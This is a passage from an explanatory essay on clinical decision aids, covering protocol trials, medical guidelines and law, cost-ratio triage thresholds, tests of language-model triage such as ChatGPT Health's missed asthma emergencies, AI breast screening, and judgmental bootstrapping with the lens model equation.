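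### Trials of protocolised care

Adopting a protocol makes a hospital's care consistent, more or less by definition, but trials have had mixed results on whether patients do better.

Computerised ventilator protocols looked very effective at first. Doctors at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City used them on 111 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. According to the project's record on Grantome, a database of research grants, 67% survived, against the 31–33% expected from historical data. But the earlier patients may have been sicker or had worse care in other ways. In a later randomised trial at ten American medical centres, patients treated under computerised protocols did not differ significantly from the others in survival or time in intensive care. They did have less organ failure and much less lung injury from overinflation. Staff followed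 94% of the computer's 38,546 instructions, so failure to follow the protocol can't explain the survival result.

Protocols have done better at weaning, the process of getting a patient off the ventilator. Typically, staff check each day whether the patient meets a list of conditions and, if so, let the patient try breathing with little or no help. Blackwood, Alderdice and colleagues reviewed trials comparing this with care that followed no weaning protocol, in *Use of weaning protocols for reducing duration of mechanical ventilation*. In the pooled results from 11 trials with 1,971 patients, time on the ventilator was 25% shorter under a protocol and time in intensive care was 10% shorter (ICU Management & Practice, 2011).

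The benefit depends on the unit and on the protocol. In *Protocolized versus non-protocolized weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, Blackwood, Burns and colleagues (2014) concluded that medical, surgical and mixed units were likely to benefit but neurosurgical units were not. One plausible reason is that a patient with a brain injury may breathe well enough but be unable to keep the airway clear.

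*Ventilation‐Weaning Protocols in Children Admitted to Pediatric Intensive Care Units* compares two protocols that both used daily checks and a breathing test. One shortened time on the ventilator by 1.2 days, and the other made no difference. In the trial that found no difference, staff turned the ventilator down to minimal settings before assessing whether a child was ready, which may have used up the time the protocol was meant to save.

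Software can also do the weaning itself. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from a set of 62 trials of closed-loop systems, with 5,052 participants. Automation shortened time on the ventilator by 24% and made patients 27% less likely to need the breathing tube put back. It probably made little or no difference to deaths, with a plausible range of 18% fewer to 7% more. Some comparison groups were already following written protocols, so these figures combine the effect of having a rule with the effect of automating it.

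The best-known case on the other side is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues reported a trial of early goal-directed therapy at one hospital in Detroit. For the first six hours, staff used a catheter in a large vein to monitor pressure and oxygen, and gave fluids, drugs and blood transfusions until the readings reached set targets. Far fewer patients died than under usual care, and hospitals in many countries adopted the protocol. Three much larger randomised trials then tested it: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE mainly in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England.

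| Trial | Hospitals | Patients | Deaths under the protocol | Deaths under usual care | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, 2001 | 1 | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% | In hospital |
| ProCESS, 2014 | 31 | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% | At 60 days |
| ARISE, 2014 | 51 | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% | At 90 days |
| ProMISe, 2015 | 56 | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% | At 90 days |

None of the three later trials found a survival advantage. In a third group of ProCESS patients, doctors followed a simpler protocol that did not require the catheter. The death rate in that group was 18.2%, which was also not significantly different from the rate under usual care.

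A common explanation is that usual care had caught up. By 2014 doctors were recognising sepsis sooner and giving antibiotics and fluids early without a protocol to prompt them. If so, the protocol may have been better than usual care at first, then lost that advantage as doctors learned from it. An aid built in 2005 to match the protocol would have kept ordering catheters and transfusions with no gain in survival over usual care by then.

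Weaning may be different because the usual failing there is delay. Busy staff can leave a patient on the ventilator for another day without anyone deciding to, and a protocol makes somebody ask each morning whether the patient still needs it. This suggests protocols help most with simple checks that people forget, and less where doctors are already paying close attention.

### Weak evidence and patients who do not fit

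Many rules, even those for weaning, rest on less evidence than their wording implies. *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021* suggests weaning protocols for adults with ARDS, but the panel graded its recommendation as weak and the certainty of the evidence as very low. No randomised trial had enrolled only patients with ARDS, so the panel relied on trials of ventilated patients in general. In those trials, protocols reduced time on the ventilator by about 29 hours, but the plausible effect on hospital deaths ranged from 30 fewer to 57 more per 1,000 patients.

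A defender of protocols can reply that the expert has the same thin evidence, plus some memories of particular patients, and doesn't grade how strong any of it is. An aid that follows a guideline can show the grade next to the recommendation. This is a fair argument against copying the expert, but it doesn't justify strictly enforcing a weak rule.

A better reason is that hospitals can learn from a rule when staff follow it. Morris, Horvat and colleagues expect more evidence-based guidelines to come from research that compares treatments during routine care. Such comparisons are much easier if patients get the version of a rule they are supposed to get.

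Even strong evidence from a trial is limited, because a trial measures an average. *Artificial intelligence systems for complex decision-making in acute care medicine* raises this objection to simple threshold protocols, including those for sepsis. A treatment might save 10 in every 100 patients of one type and kill 4 in every 100 of another. In a trial with equal numbers of each, it would save a net 3 in 100, and a protocol based on that trial would give it to both types. The paper concludes that no protocol should operate without expert oversight from a human or an AI. But overseeing a protocol does not mean replacing it, and the expert can improve on it only by telling the two types of patient apart. If the expert can explain how, the protocol can include the distinction.

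Protocols are harder to write for patients with several diseases, because guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time and the treatment for one can be dangerous in another. A patient with heart disease may have good reason to take a beta-blocker, but some beta-blockers can bring on an attack if the patient also has asthma. Software handles a known clash between two conditions easily. But ten common diseases form 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, and few trials study any of them. *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* (Gencturk, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2024) describes work on this problem in CAREPATH, a project that turns guidelines into decision support for people with several conditions, including dementia. Such a project can reconcile existing guidelines, but it can't provide evidence about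 combinations that trials haven't studied.

Protocols can suit conditions on a hospital ward as poorly as those on a battlefield because they are developed in carefully controlled settings, as *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* points out. Clinicians who deviate from them for this reason are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Changing a rule can also take years. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group that issues guidelines, recommended early goal-directed therapy in 2004 and kept it in its full guidelines until the 2016 edition dropped it. Turning knowledge into a product is slow too. Jouvet and colleagues report that SmartCare, a commercial weaning system, took more than a decade to go from conception to market.

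An aid that retrieves the guideline text could shorten part of this delay, because a hospital can replace the text overnight without rebuilding the aid. An aid trained on a doctor's past decisions would keep recommending the old treatment until the doctor changed practice and then made enough new decisions for it to learn from. But most of the delay in the sepsis case came from waiting for the trials, which no software would have shortened.

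### Norms suited to a role

A more general argument for rules comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. Much of that work tries to align AI systems with people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms.

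Advocates of a protocol argue that an expert's preferences are a poor standard for the aid, because they shift over time and between contexts and because other people help to shape them. A colonel who has just lost several soldiers may favour the unit more strongly than a month earlier. Both preferences are real, so an engineer needs some other standard to decide which one the aid should copy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reinterpret how developers already train chatbots. The people who compare a model's answers are usually judging which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which they would like for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard. An expert's triage decisions could also be read as evidence of what good triage is. If so, an engineer has grounds to discard the trusted doctor's lapses and the gap between men and women, because they are failures to meet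 the standard the doctor was trying to apply.

When a decision affects many people, adding up their preferences requires a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and people are unlikely ever to agree on one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far easier to agree on norms and principles. For example, people can accept "treat the most urgent first" without settling what each possible outcome is worth. They suggest that the standard should ideally be one that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

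People may still fail to agree. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each party run its own system, aligned with its own goals. This wouldn't work for triage, because blood given to one casualty is no longer available for another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest using the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. Somebody then has to guess what those norms would be, and if the colonel guesses, the result may again be the colonel's own view.

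This reasoning only partly supports existing protocols. Specialists write most clinical guidelines, often with little say for patients, although NICE puts lay members on its committees. Such a guideline sets a norm for a role without the agreement of the people it affects. If those people did negotiate a norm, they might well choose one that leaves room for a doctor's judgment.

### What regulators and courts ask for

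US law regulates some decision aids more lightly if clinicians can check their reasons. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the exclusion. To qualify, the software must work from ordinary medical information, without analysing images or signals such as heart traces, and must offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

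FDA is fairly specific about what counts as showing the basis for a recommendation. In the version of its guidance dated 29 January 2026, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, it recommends that developers say whom the software is for, what information it needs and, in plain language, how they built and tested it, including the data they relied on. For each patient, the software should point out relevant facts and any missing information. In one of FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure qualifies because it names the guidelines it uses and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. A tool that ranks treatments for depression fails, partly because it does not identify the studies that best match the patient.

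These recommendations don't rule out copying an expert. FDA mentions an expert panel as one approach that a developer might describe, and it accepts sets of orders tailored to a clinician's preference. But a guideline has a version number and citations that the user can look up. A user who is told that a respected colleague usually refers such patients has much less to review.

The chest-pain aid would probably be a device whether it copied an expert or followed a protocol. FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation, and that people rely on software more when they are hurried. It therefore treats software that flags a possible heart attack from reports of heart traces and blood tests as a device. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as weight and smoking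 can avoid FDA oversight, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't said when a decision is "time critical". A device can still be sold, but it is subject to FDA oversight, which can include review before sale.

The rules for language models are still in progress. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the FDA's idea of assessing a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. An aid that carried out triage alone would rate high on both measures, whether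 it followed a protocol or copied an expert.

A patient who sues an American doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances, and expert witnesses usually testify to what that is. Departing from a guideline is therefore not negligence in itself. Courts often admit guidelines as evidence but differ on how much weight to give them, and a doctor who had a good reason for the departure can defend it. Many states also protect doctors who follow an approach that a respectable minority of the profession accepts.

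Following standard practice gives doctors good but incomplete protection from liability. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found two ophthalmologists liable for not testing a patient for glaucoma, even though the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Few courts have followed that decision. In the 1990s Maine tried the opposite approach, letting doctors in certain specialties cite compliance with approved guidelines as a defence but barring patients from citing the same guidelines against them.

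At the chest-pain clinic, a doctor takes a greater legal risk by sending a patient home against the protocol than by referring one against it. A doctor who refers the patient at 12% when the protocol is to wait has probably wasted an afternoon of the patient's time and some money, which is little to sue over. If the protocol was to refer and the doctor sent home a patient who then had a heart attack, the patient's lawyer would show the jury the protocol. Showing that the aid had recommended this by faithfully copying a respected colleague would not help the doctor much, unless other competent doctors would also have sent the patient home.

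## The case for separating predictions from priorities

The trusted doctor refers a patient at 12% risk, while the protocol has the patient wait. The doctor may think such patients are sicker than the protocol implies, or may be more concerned about missing an emergency. The two decisions alone don't show which, and an aid that copies either one adopts both its prediction and its priorities.

Some researchers prefer to build the aid in two parts. The first estimates how likely an emergency is, based on patient outcomes. The second is the cost ratio, a number the clinic openly chooses for how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. The clinic can then change either part without changing the other. If follow-up shows that the risk is really 6%, the clinic updates the prediction. If the nearest emergency department is overwhelmed in January, the clinic can lower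 the ratio and leave the predicted risk as it is.

### From a probability to a decision

Call the probability of an emergency p, count an unnecessary referral as a cost of 1, and count a missed emergency as a cost of R. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of pR, because the cost arises only if there is an emergency. Referring the patient has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the trip is wasted only if there isn't one. Referral is the cheaper choice when pR is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

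p > 1/(1 + R)

With a ratio of 10, meaning that one missed emergency counts as much as 10 unnecessary trips, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, so the patient at 12% goes to hospital. With a ratio of 5, it is 1/6, or 16.7%, and the same patient goes home. For 100 such patients, referring them all means 88 unnecessary trips, while sending them all home means 12 missed emergencies. Those 12 misses count as much as 120 trips at a ratio of 10, which is more than 88, but only 60 at a ratio of 5.

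At a 12% risk, referring and not referring tie when the ratio is 88/12, or about 7.3. If the doctor and the protocol both use the 12% estimate, the doctor's ratio must be above 7.3 and the protocol's must be below it. If they instead both use a ratio of 5 and the doctor refers because he thinks the risk is 20%, follow-up could show which risk estimate is right.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

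The fullest test of this idea examined ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions that launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 invented cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms, producing 960 responses. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each case. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

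Those 64 responses came from just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool missed none in another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, so the results don't show that it misses half of all emergencies. Its explanations in the asthma case noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In borderline cases, where the physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a visit within two days, the tool recommended the visit 73% of the time.

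Yamin and colleagues investigated whether the tool had misjudged the risks or had acted on them with the wrong priorities. They could no longer access the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran it, and several others. They asked each model separately for probabilities and recommendations, then calculated which relative weighting of missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals best explained its decisions, given its own probabilities. A model that refers most patients when it puts the probability of an emergency above 20%, and few when it puts it below, behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary referral, because 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. The calculation fits a smooth curve, so it can tolerate a few inconsistent decisions near the threshold.

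The models' probabilities ranked the patients very well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the models that Yamin and colleagues highlight gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies, while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital. The other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarms for 12% to 28% of non-emergencies. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the gap came from an unstated priority on avoiding unnecessary referrals.

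Priorities only partly explain the missed emergencies. Referring patients based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than the tool did, at the same rate of false alarms. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making any more unnecessary referrals. Changing priorities alone usually causes some extra false alarms, so the instruction probably also brought the model's decisions closer to its own estimates.

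The labels are also a problem, because a physician's opinion that a patient should go to an emergency department already includes a view of how much risk is acceptable. The experiment separates the model's priorities from its probabilities, but the standard it uses to judge the model still includes the physicians' priorities. A label such as "had a heart attack within 30 days" would avoid most of this problem.

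The answer format is a rival explanation, because Ramaswamy and colleagues made the tool choose one of four letters. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five other models on an asthma case, 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to pick a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models recommended it 6 and 0 times when picking a letter and 25 times each in their own words, while two Claude models recommended it all 25 times in both formats.

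That effect is large, but it may not explain the failures in the original test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to ChatGPT Health. When they gave GPT-5.2 the original prompts for the cases ChatGPT Health had failed, it got all 32 right, even though the prompts still required a letter as the answer. Their follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), found that multiple choice helps some models and hurts others. Yamin and colleagues also forced a yes-or-no answer, so a clinic that wants to know a model's cost ratio should measure it in the format its staff will use.

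Comparing how often models recommend too little and too much urgency helps to separate their priorities from their skill. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to recommend unnecessary urgency more often, as one would expect if they differed in their priorities. By contrast, in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of cases and too much in 5.3%, compared with 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. The difference in excess urgency could easily be chance, but Grok's extra misses did not come with fewer false alarms. Changing how Grok weighs the two errors would trade one for the other, so reducing both would require better estimates.

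### How far a stated ratio steers a model

The models that Yamin and colleagues tested all had default ratios that favoured safety, moderately or strongly, but these ratios shifted with how much the model reasoned before answering. A hospital that reduced the model's reasoning to save money could therefore change its referral policy without noticing.

Yamin and colleagues then stated the ratio in the prompt, varying it from 1:100, which treats an unnecessary referral as far worse than a missed emergency, to 100:1. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely over most of the range when they could reason first. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes.

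A clinic can avoid the problem by using the model only to estimate a probability and applying the threshold itself. This works as intended only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 12 in 100 of the patients given a 12% risk really have an emergency. Most of the models were poorly calibrated. If a model doubles every risk, patients whose true risk is 6% are given a 12% risk. With a ratio of 10, the clinic would refer them all, though they should wait.

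As a remedy, Yamin and colleagues propose choosing the cut-off using cases that local clinicians have reviewed. The clinic tries each possible cut-off, adds up the harm from the resulting errors, and keeps the one with the lowest total. For the model that doubles every risk, the clinic would choose a cut-off of about 18% instead of 9%. This method needs only a modest number of cases, but the clinic has to repeat it whenever the model or the mix of patients changes.

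### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening provides the best evidence on aids judged by outcomes. Transpara, a commercial program, scores each mammogram for cancer risk. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the scores run from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each level. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it correctly classifies most of the cancers found at screening and about half of those that appear between screenings. Radiologists had not caught the latter group, so the program does more than reproduce their readings.

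*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without an AI program. Without the program, two radiologists read every scan. With it, two radiologists read the highest-risk scans and one read the rest, and the program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

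| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether the program made this figure much worse, and found that it did not. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the results apply to radiologists working with the program, not to the program alone.

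An older Norwegian study better shows what an aid would lose by copying the radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* includes 305 cancers found between screenings in women whom radiologists had cleared. An AI system gave its highest score to 122 (40%) of these women's screening scans, compared with about 9% of the scans from women without cancer. An aid trained to agree with the radiologists would have learned to treat all 305 as clear. With the cut-off set to give the same rate of false alarms, the system found about the same share of all cancers as the first radiologist (68.3% and 68.6%), but it caught some that the radiologist had not.

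Screening also shows that people can change priorities without retraining a model. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Danish researchers applied two cut-offs to the same AI scores. One matched the share of cancers that the first radiologist caught, and the other matched the share of healthy women that the radiologist cleared.

### Language models compared with physicians

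Language models learn mostly from text, much of it written by clinicians, but the best ones now diagnose more accurately than doctors in several strong comparisons. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested an OpenAI model on real emergency department records in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The model outperformed two experienced physicians using only the information the physicians had at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

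In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test in which the doctor or the machine had to gather the facts step by step. Their system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it first decides what to ask the patient, then orders tests and revises its theories as results come in. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while general physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1%, even though they could consult reference works. On 325 records of emergency admissions, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

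Specialists would probably have done better than generalists on the journal cases, which are published because they are unusual. On the emergency records, which are closer to the clinic's work, an aid that perfectly copied the physicians' diagnoses would have been wrong more than half the time. Naming the right disease is also a different skill from estimating a risk accurately. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, as the poor calibration found by Yamin and colleagues illustrates.

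A clinic that copies its trusted doctor's estimates of risk may now be losing a good deal of accuracy, but it can keep the doctor's priorities without losing any. If the doctor thinks that a missed emergency is ten times worse than an unnecessary referral, the clinic can apply that ratio to a more accurate estimate than the doctor's. The main exception is when the doctor relies on a cue that only they can observe, such as the patient's colour, which the aid can't use unless somebody records it.

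### Late and missing outcomes

Outcomes can take years to appear. The women in the Swedish trial joined in 2021 and 2022, and the full results came out in January 2026. The delay is a serious drawback for screening, where the software may have changed several times by then. It matters much less for chest pain, since a missed heart attack usually becomes apparent within weeks.

Missing outcomes are more dangerous because they can mislead an aid even when it has plenty of data. In this problem, known as selective labels, earlier decisions determine whose outcomes are observed. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant, and judges don't release people at random.

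Suppose 200 patients have the same chart, with an average risk of 12%. Half of them look grey and sweaty, which nobody writes down, and 20 of those 100 have an emergency. The other 100 look well, and 4 of them have an emergency. The doctor refers everyone who looks ill and sends the rest home. An aid trained on the hospital's records, which cover only the referred patients, will estimate the risk at 20%. An aid trained only on the patients who went home will estimate it at 4%. Even with a ratio of 10, the second aid would send all 200 home, including the 24 with emergencies, and collecting ten times as many records of the same kind wouldn't help.

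MAI-DxO's results have this sort of gap. All of its emergency cases were patients admitted to a hospital, so its 80.3% result is weak evidence of how it would do with patients a doctor would have sent home. A triage aid has to find the missed emergencies among those patients.

Treatment can also distort outcomes. In the 1990s, researchers training a system to predict deaths from pneumonia found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients died less often because doctors recognised the danger and sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their death rate.

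The best solution is to follow everyone up. Gommers and colleagues counted the cancers that appeared in the two years after screening, in women the radiologists had cleared as well as those they had recalled. The clinic could telephone every chest-pain patient after a month. It could also decide at random whether to refer patients close to the threshold, for whom referring and waiting are about equally defensible. Courts can't easily do either, though Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made some progress with bail by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

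Experts have the same problem. A trusted doctor seldom hears about a patient who went home and had a heart attack in another town, so the doctor learns from the same incomplete record and has no list of which outcomes are missing.

### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

An aid can make accurate predictions and still do harm if what it predicts is a poor proxy for what people care about. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how ill the patient would be. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked the Black patients as needing less help. Bail aids that predict new arrests have a similar problem, because arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits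 crimes.

Even a biopsy result is only a proxy for whether finding a cancer helps the woman. In the Swedish trial, screening with the program found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after those two years, or not at all. Finding a slow cancer early may save a woman's life, but if the cancer would never have harmed her, finding it exposes her to unnecessary treatment. A biopsy can't distinguish these cases, and a trial would have to follow the women for much longer to do so.

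Proxies are a strong reason to examine an outcome before building an aid to predict it, but a weaker reason to copy an expert instead. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem because the program's developers had stated that it predicted cost, which the researchers could compare with direct measures of illness. A doctor who underrates the needs of Black patients has no stated target to inspect.

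### Who chooses the ratio

However good the predictions become, someone still has to choose the ratio, and it depends on circumstances unrelated to the patient's heart. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, penalizes errors differently for different health systems. Where hospitals have room, treating an emergency locally carries a penalty of 50. Where they are nearly full, referring a patient who could have been treated locally carries a penalty of 8, and missed emergencies carry only a moderate penalty. Much of the harm from an unnecessary referral falls on other patients, because it adds to crowding, which *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes is associated with worse outcomes.

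Few people can readily say how many times worse a missed heart attack is than a wasted afternoon. An easier question is how many unnecessary trips they would accept to catch one emergency. A ratio of 10 sets the referral threshold at 1/11. Among patients at that threshold, one in 11 has an emergency, so the clinic accepts up to ten unnecessary trips to catch one. Doctors, managers and patients can debate that number without knowing any statistics. The clinic could also try to infer the trusted doctor's ratio from past referrals, but a doctor who refers a patient at 12% risk may have a high ratio or may just have overestimated the risk.

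A single ratio is also too crude for some decisions. Under it, all missed emergencies count as equally bad, though a missed heart attack usually does more damage than a missed kidney stone. All unnecessary referrals count the same too, though the trip is harder on a frail 90-year-old. The clinic can add more weights to handle such cases, but each one is another number to agree on, and at some point its staff will lose track of what they have chosen.

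There is also a political objection to publishing the ratio. A hospital that publishes a ratio of 5 states in writing that it will miss some emergencies to spare other people a trip, and a bereaved family's lawyer will quote it. A hospital whose protocol has patients at 12% risk wait makes the same trade without publishing the number. Hospitals therefore have a reason to prefer the protocol, but patients bear the consequences either way and have more to gain from seeing the number.

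## When a model of one expert outperforms that expert

When outcomes are late or missing, a clinic can ask an expert to judge a few hundred cases, fit an equation to those judgments, and use the equation in the expert's place. This method is called judgmental bootstrapping and is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also called bootstrapping. The equation is often more accurate than the expert, even though it is fitted without any data on patient outcomes.

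The usual method is linear regression. An engineer records what the expert sees about each patient as numbers, such as age, blood pressure and how long the pain has lasted. Psychologists call these cues. The expert rates each patient's risk, and the regression finds the weight for each cue that brings the weighted sum closest to the expert's ratings. If the expert's ratings tend to rise by two points for every ten years of age, the equation adds two points per decade for every patient. Unlike the expert, the equation also gives the same chart the same score every time.

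Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explains the model's advantage with the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely callers are to kill themselves. Boredom, tiredness and illness make the psychologist rate identical callers differently. This random variation has nothing to do with the callers, so it can only weaken the correlation between the ratings and what the callers later do. A regression fitted to the psychologist's ratings removes the variation, and fitting it doesn't require knowing what happened to the callers.

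The idea predates 1970. Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson taught people to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. By the end of training, one person's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones, and a linear model of those answers correlated 0.89. The model did better even though the experimenters' rule was not linear, so the person had learned something about the rule that the model could not represent.

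### The lens model equation

A linear copy discards the expert's random variation, but it also discards any good judgment that does not fit a weighted sum. For example, a doctor may worry about a normal blood pressure reading only in a patient whose pressure is usually high. The lens model equation, which psychologists use to analyse judgments, measures both effects:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

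| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | The judge's accuracy: the correlation between the judgments and the criterion |
| Re | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion |
| Rs | How closely a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own judgments |
| G | The correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums, which is high if the judge weights the cues about as the facts warrant |
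| C | The correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, which is positive if the judge tends to depart from the weighted sum in the right direction |

The derivation of the equation starts by putting the criterion and the judgments on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Regression then splits each into a part that the cues predict and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues. The predicted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). The predicted parts contribute G·Re·Rs to the judge's accuracy, and the remainders contribute the rest. A predicted part and a remainder contribute nothing together, because they are uncorrelated.

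The copy keeps only the predicted part of the judgments. Dividing that part's contribution, G·Re·Rs, by its standard deviation, Rs, gives the copy's accuracy, which is G·Re. Goldberg then subtracts the judge's accuracy from the copy's:

copy − judge = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first term is the gain from applying the judge's weights consistently, and the second is the loss of good judgment that the weights don't capture. If a weighted sum describes the judge perfectly, Rs is 1 and both terms are zero, so the copy is exactly as accurate as the judge. If a weighted sum predicts the criterion perfectly, Re is 1 and the second term is zero, so the copy outperforms any inconsistent judge whose accuracy is above zero.

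Psychologists often call Rs the judge's consistency, which can be misleading. A doctor who follows a complicated rule exactly will also have a low Rs, because a weighted sum describes the rule badly. To tell this apart from inconsistency, researchers have to show the doctor the same charts more than once.

### Goldberg's psychologists

Goldberg tested the method on 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, from seven hospitals and clinics. Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate how psychotic each patient seemed from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. This looked like a hard test for a linear copy, because clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered more than any single score.

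On average, the psychologists had a G of 0.68, an Re of 0.46, an Rs of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. Their copies gained 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.072, from consistency. They lost 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.046, by leaving out the psychologists' good judgment outside the weighted sum. This loss cancelled more than half of the benefit of consistency, leaving a net gain of 0.026 (0.028 with Goldberg's unrounded figures). With a C above about 0.13, the psychologists would have outperformed their copies.

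| | Psychologist's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Of the 29 copies, 86% were more accurate than the psychologists they came from, and none was much worse. When Goldberg fitted each copy to a tenth of the patients and tested it only on the rest, the copy was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

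A simple formula derived from the actual diagnoses did better still. It added three of the scores, subtracted two others, and had an accuracy of 0.44. This improved on the typical psychologist by 0.16, more than five times the improvement from copying. But other clinicians had made those diagnoses, so even this formula predicted expert opinion.

The choice of psychologist also mattered more than the copying itself. The best copy, at 0.43, almost equalled the formula, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best psychologist to copy without knowing the diagnoses. A psychologist's Rs had no relationship to accuracy, so a clinic that copies its most consistent doctor may be copying an inaccurate one.

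### How much copying usually gains

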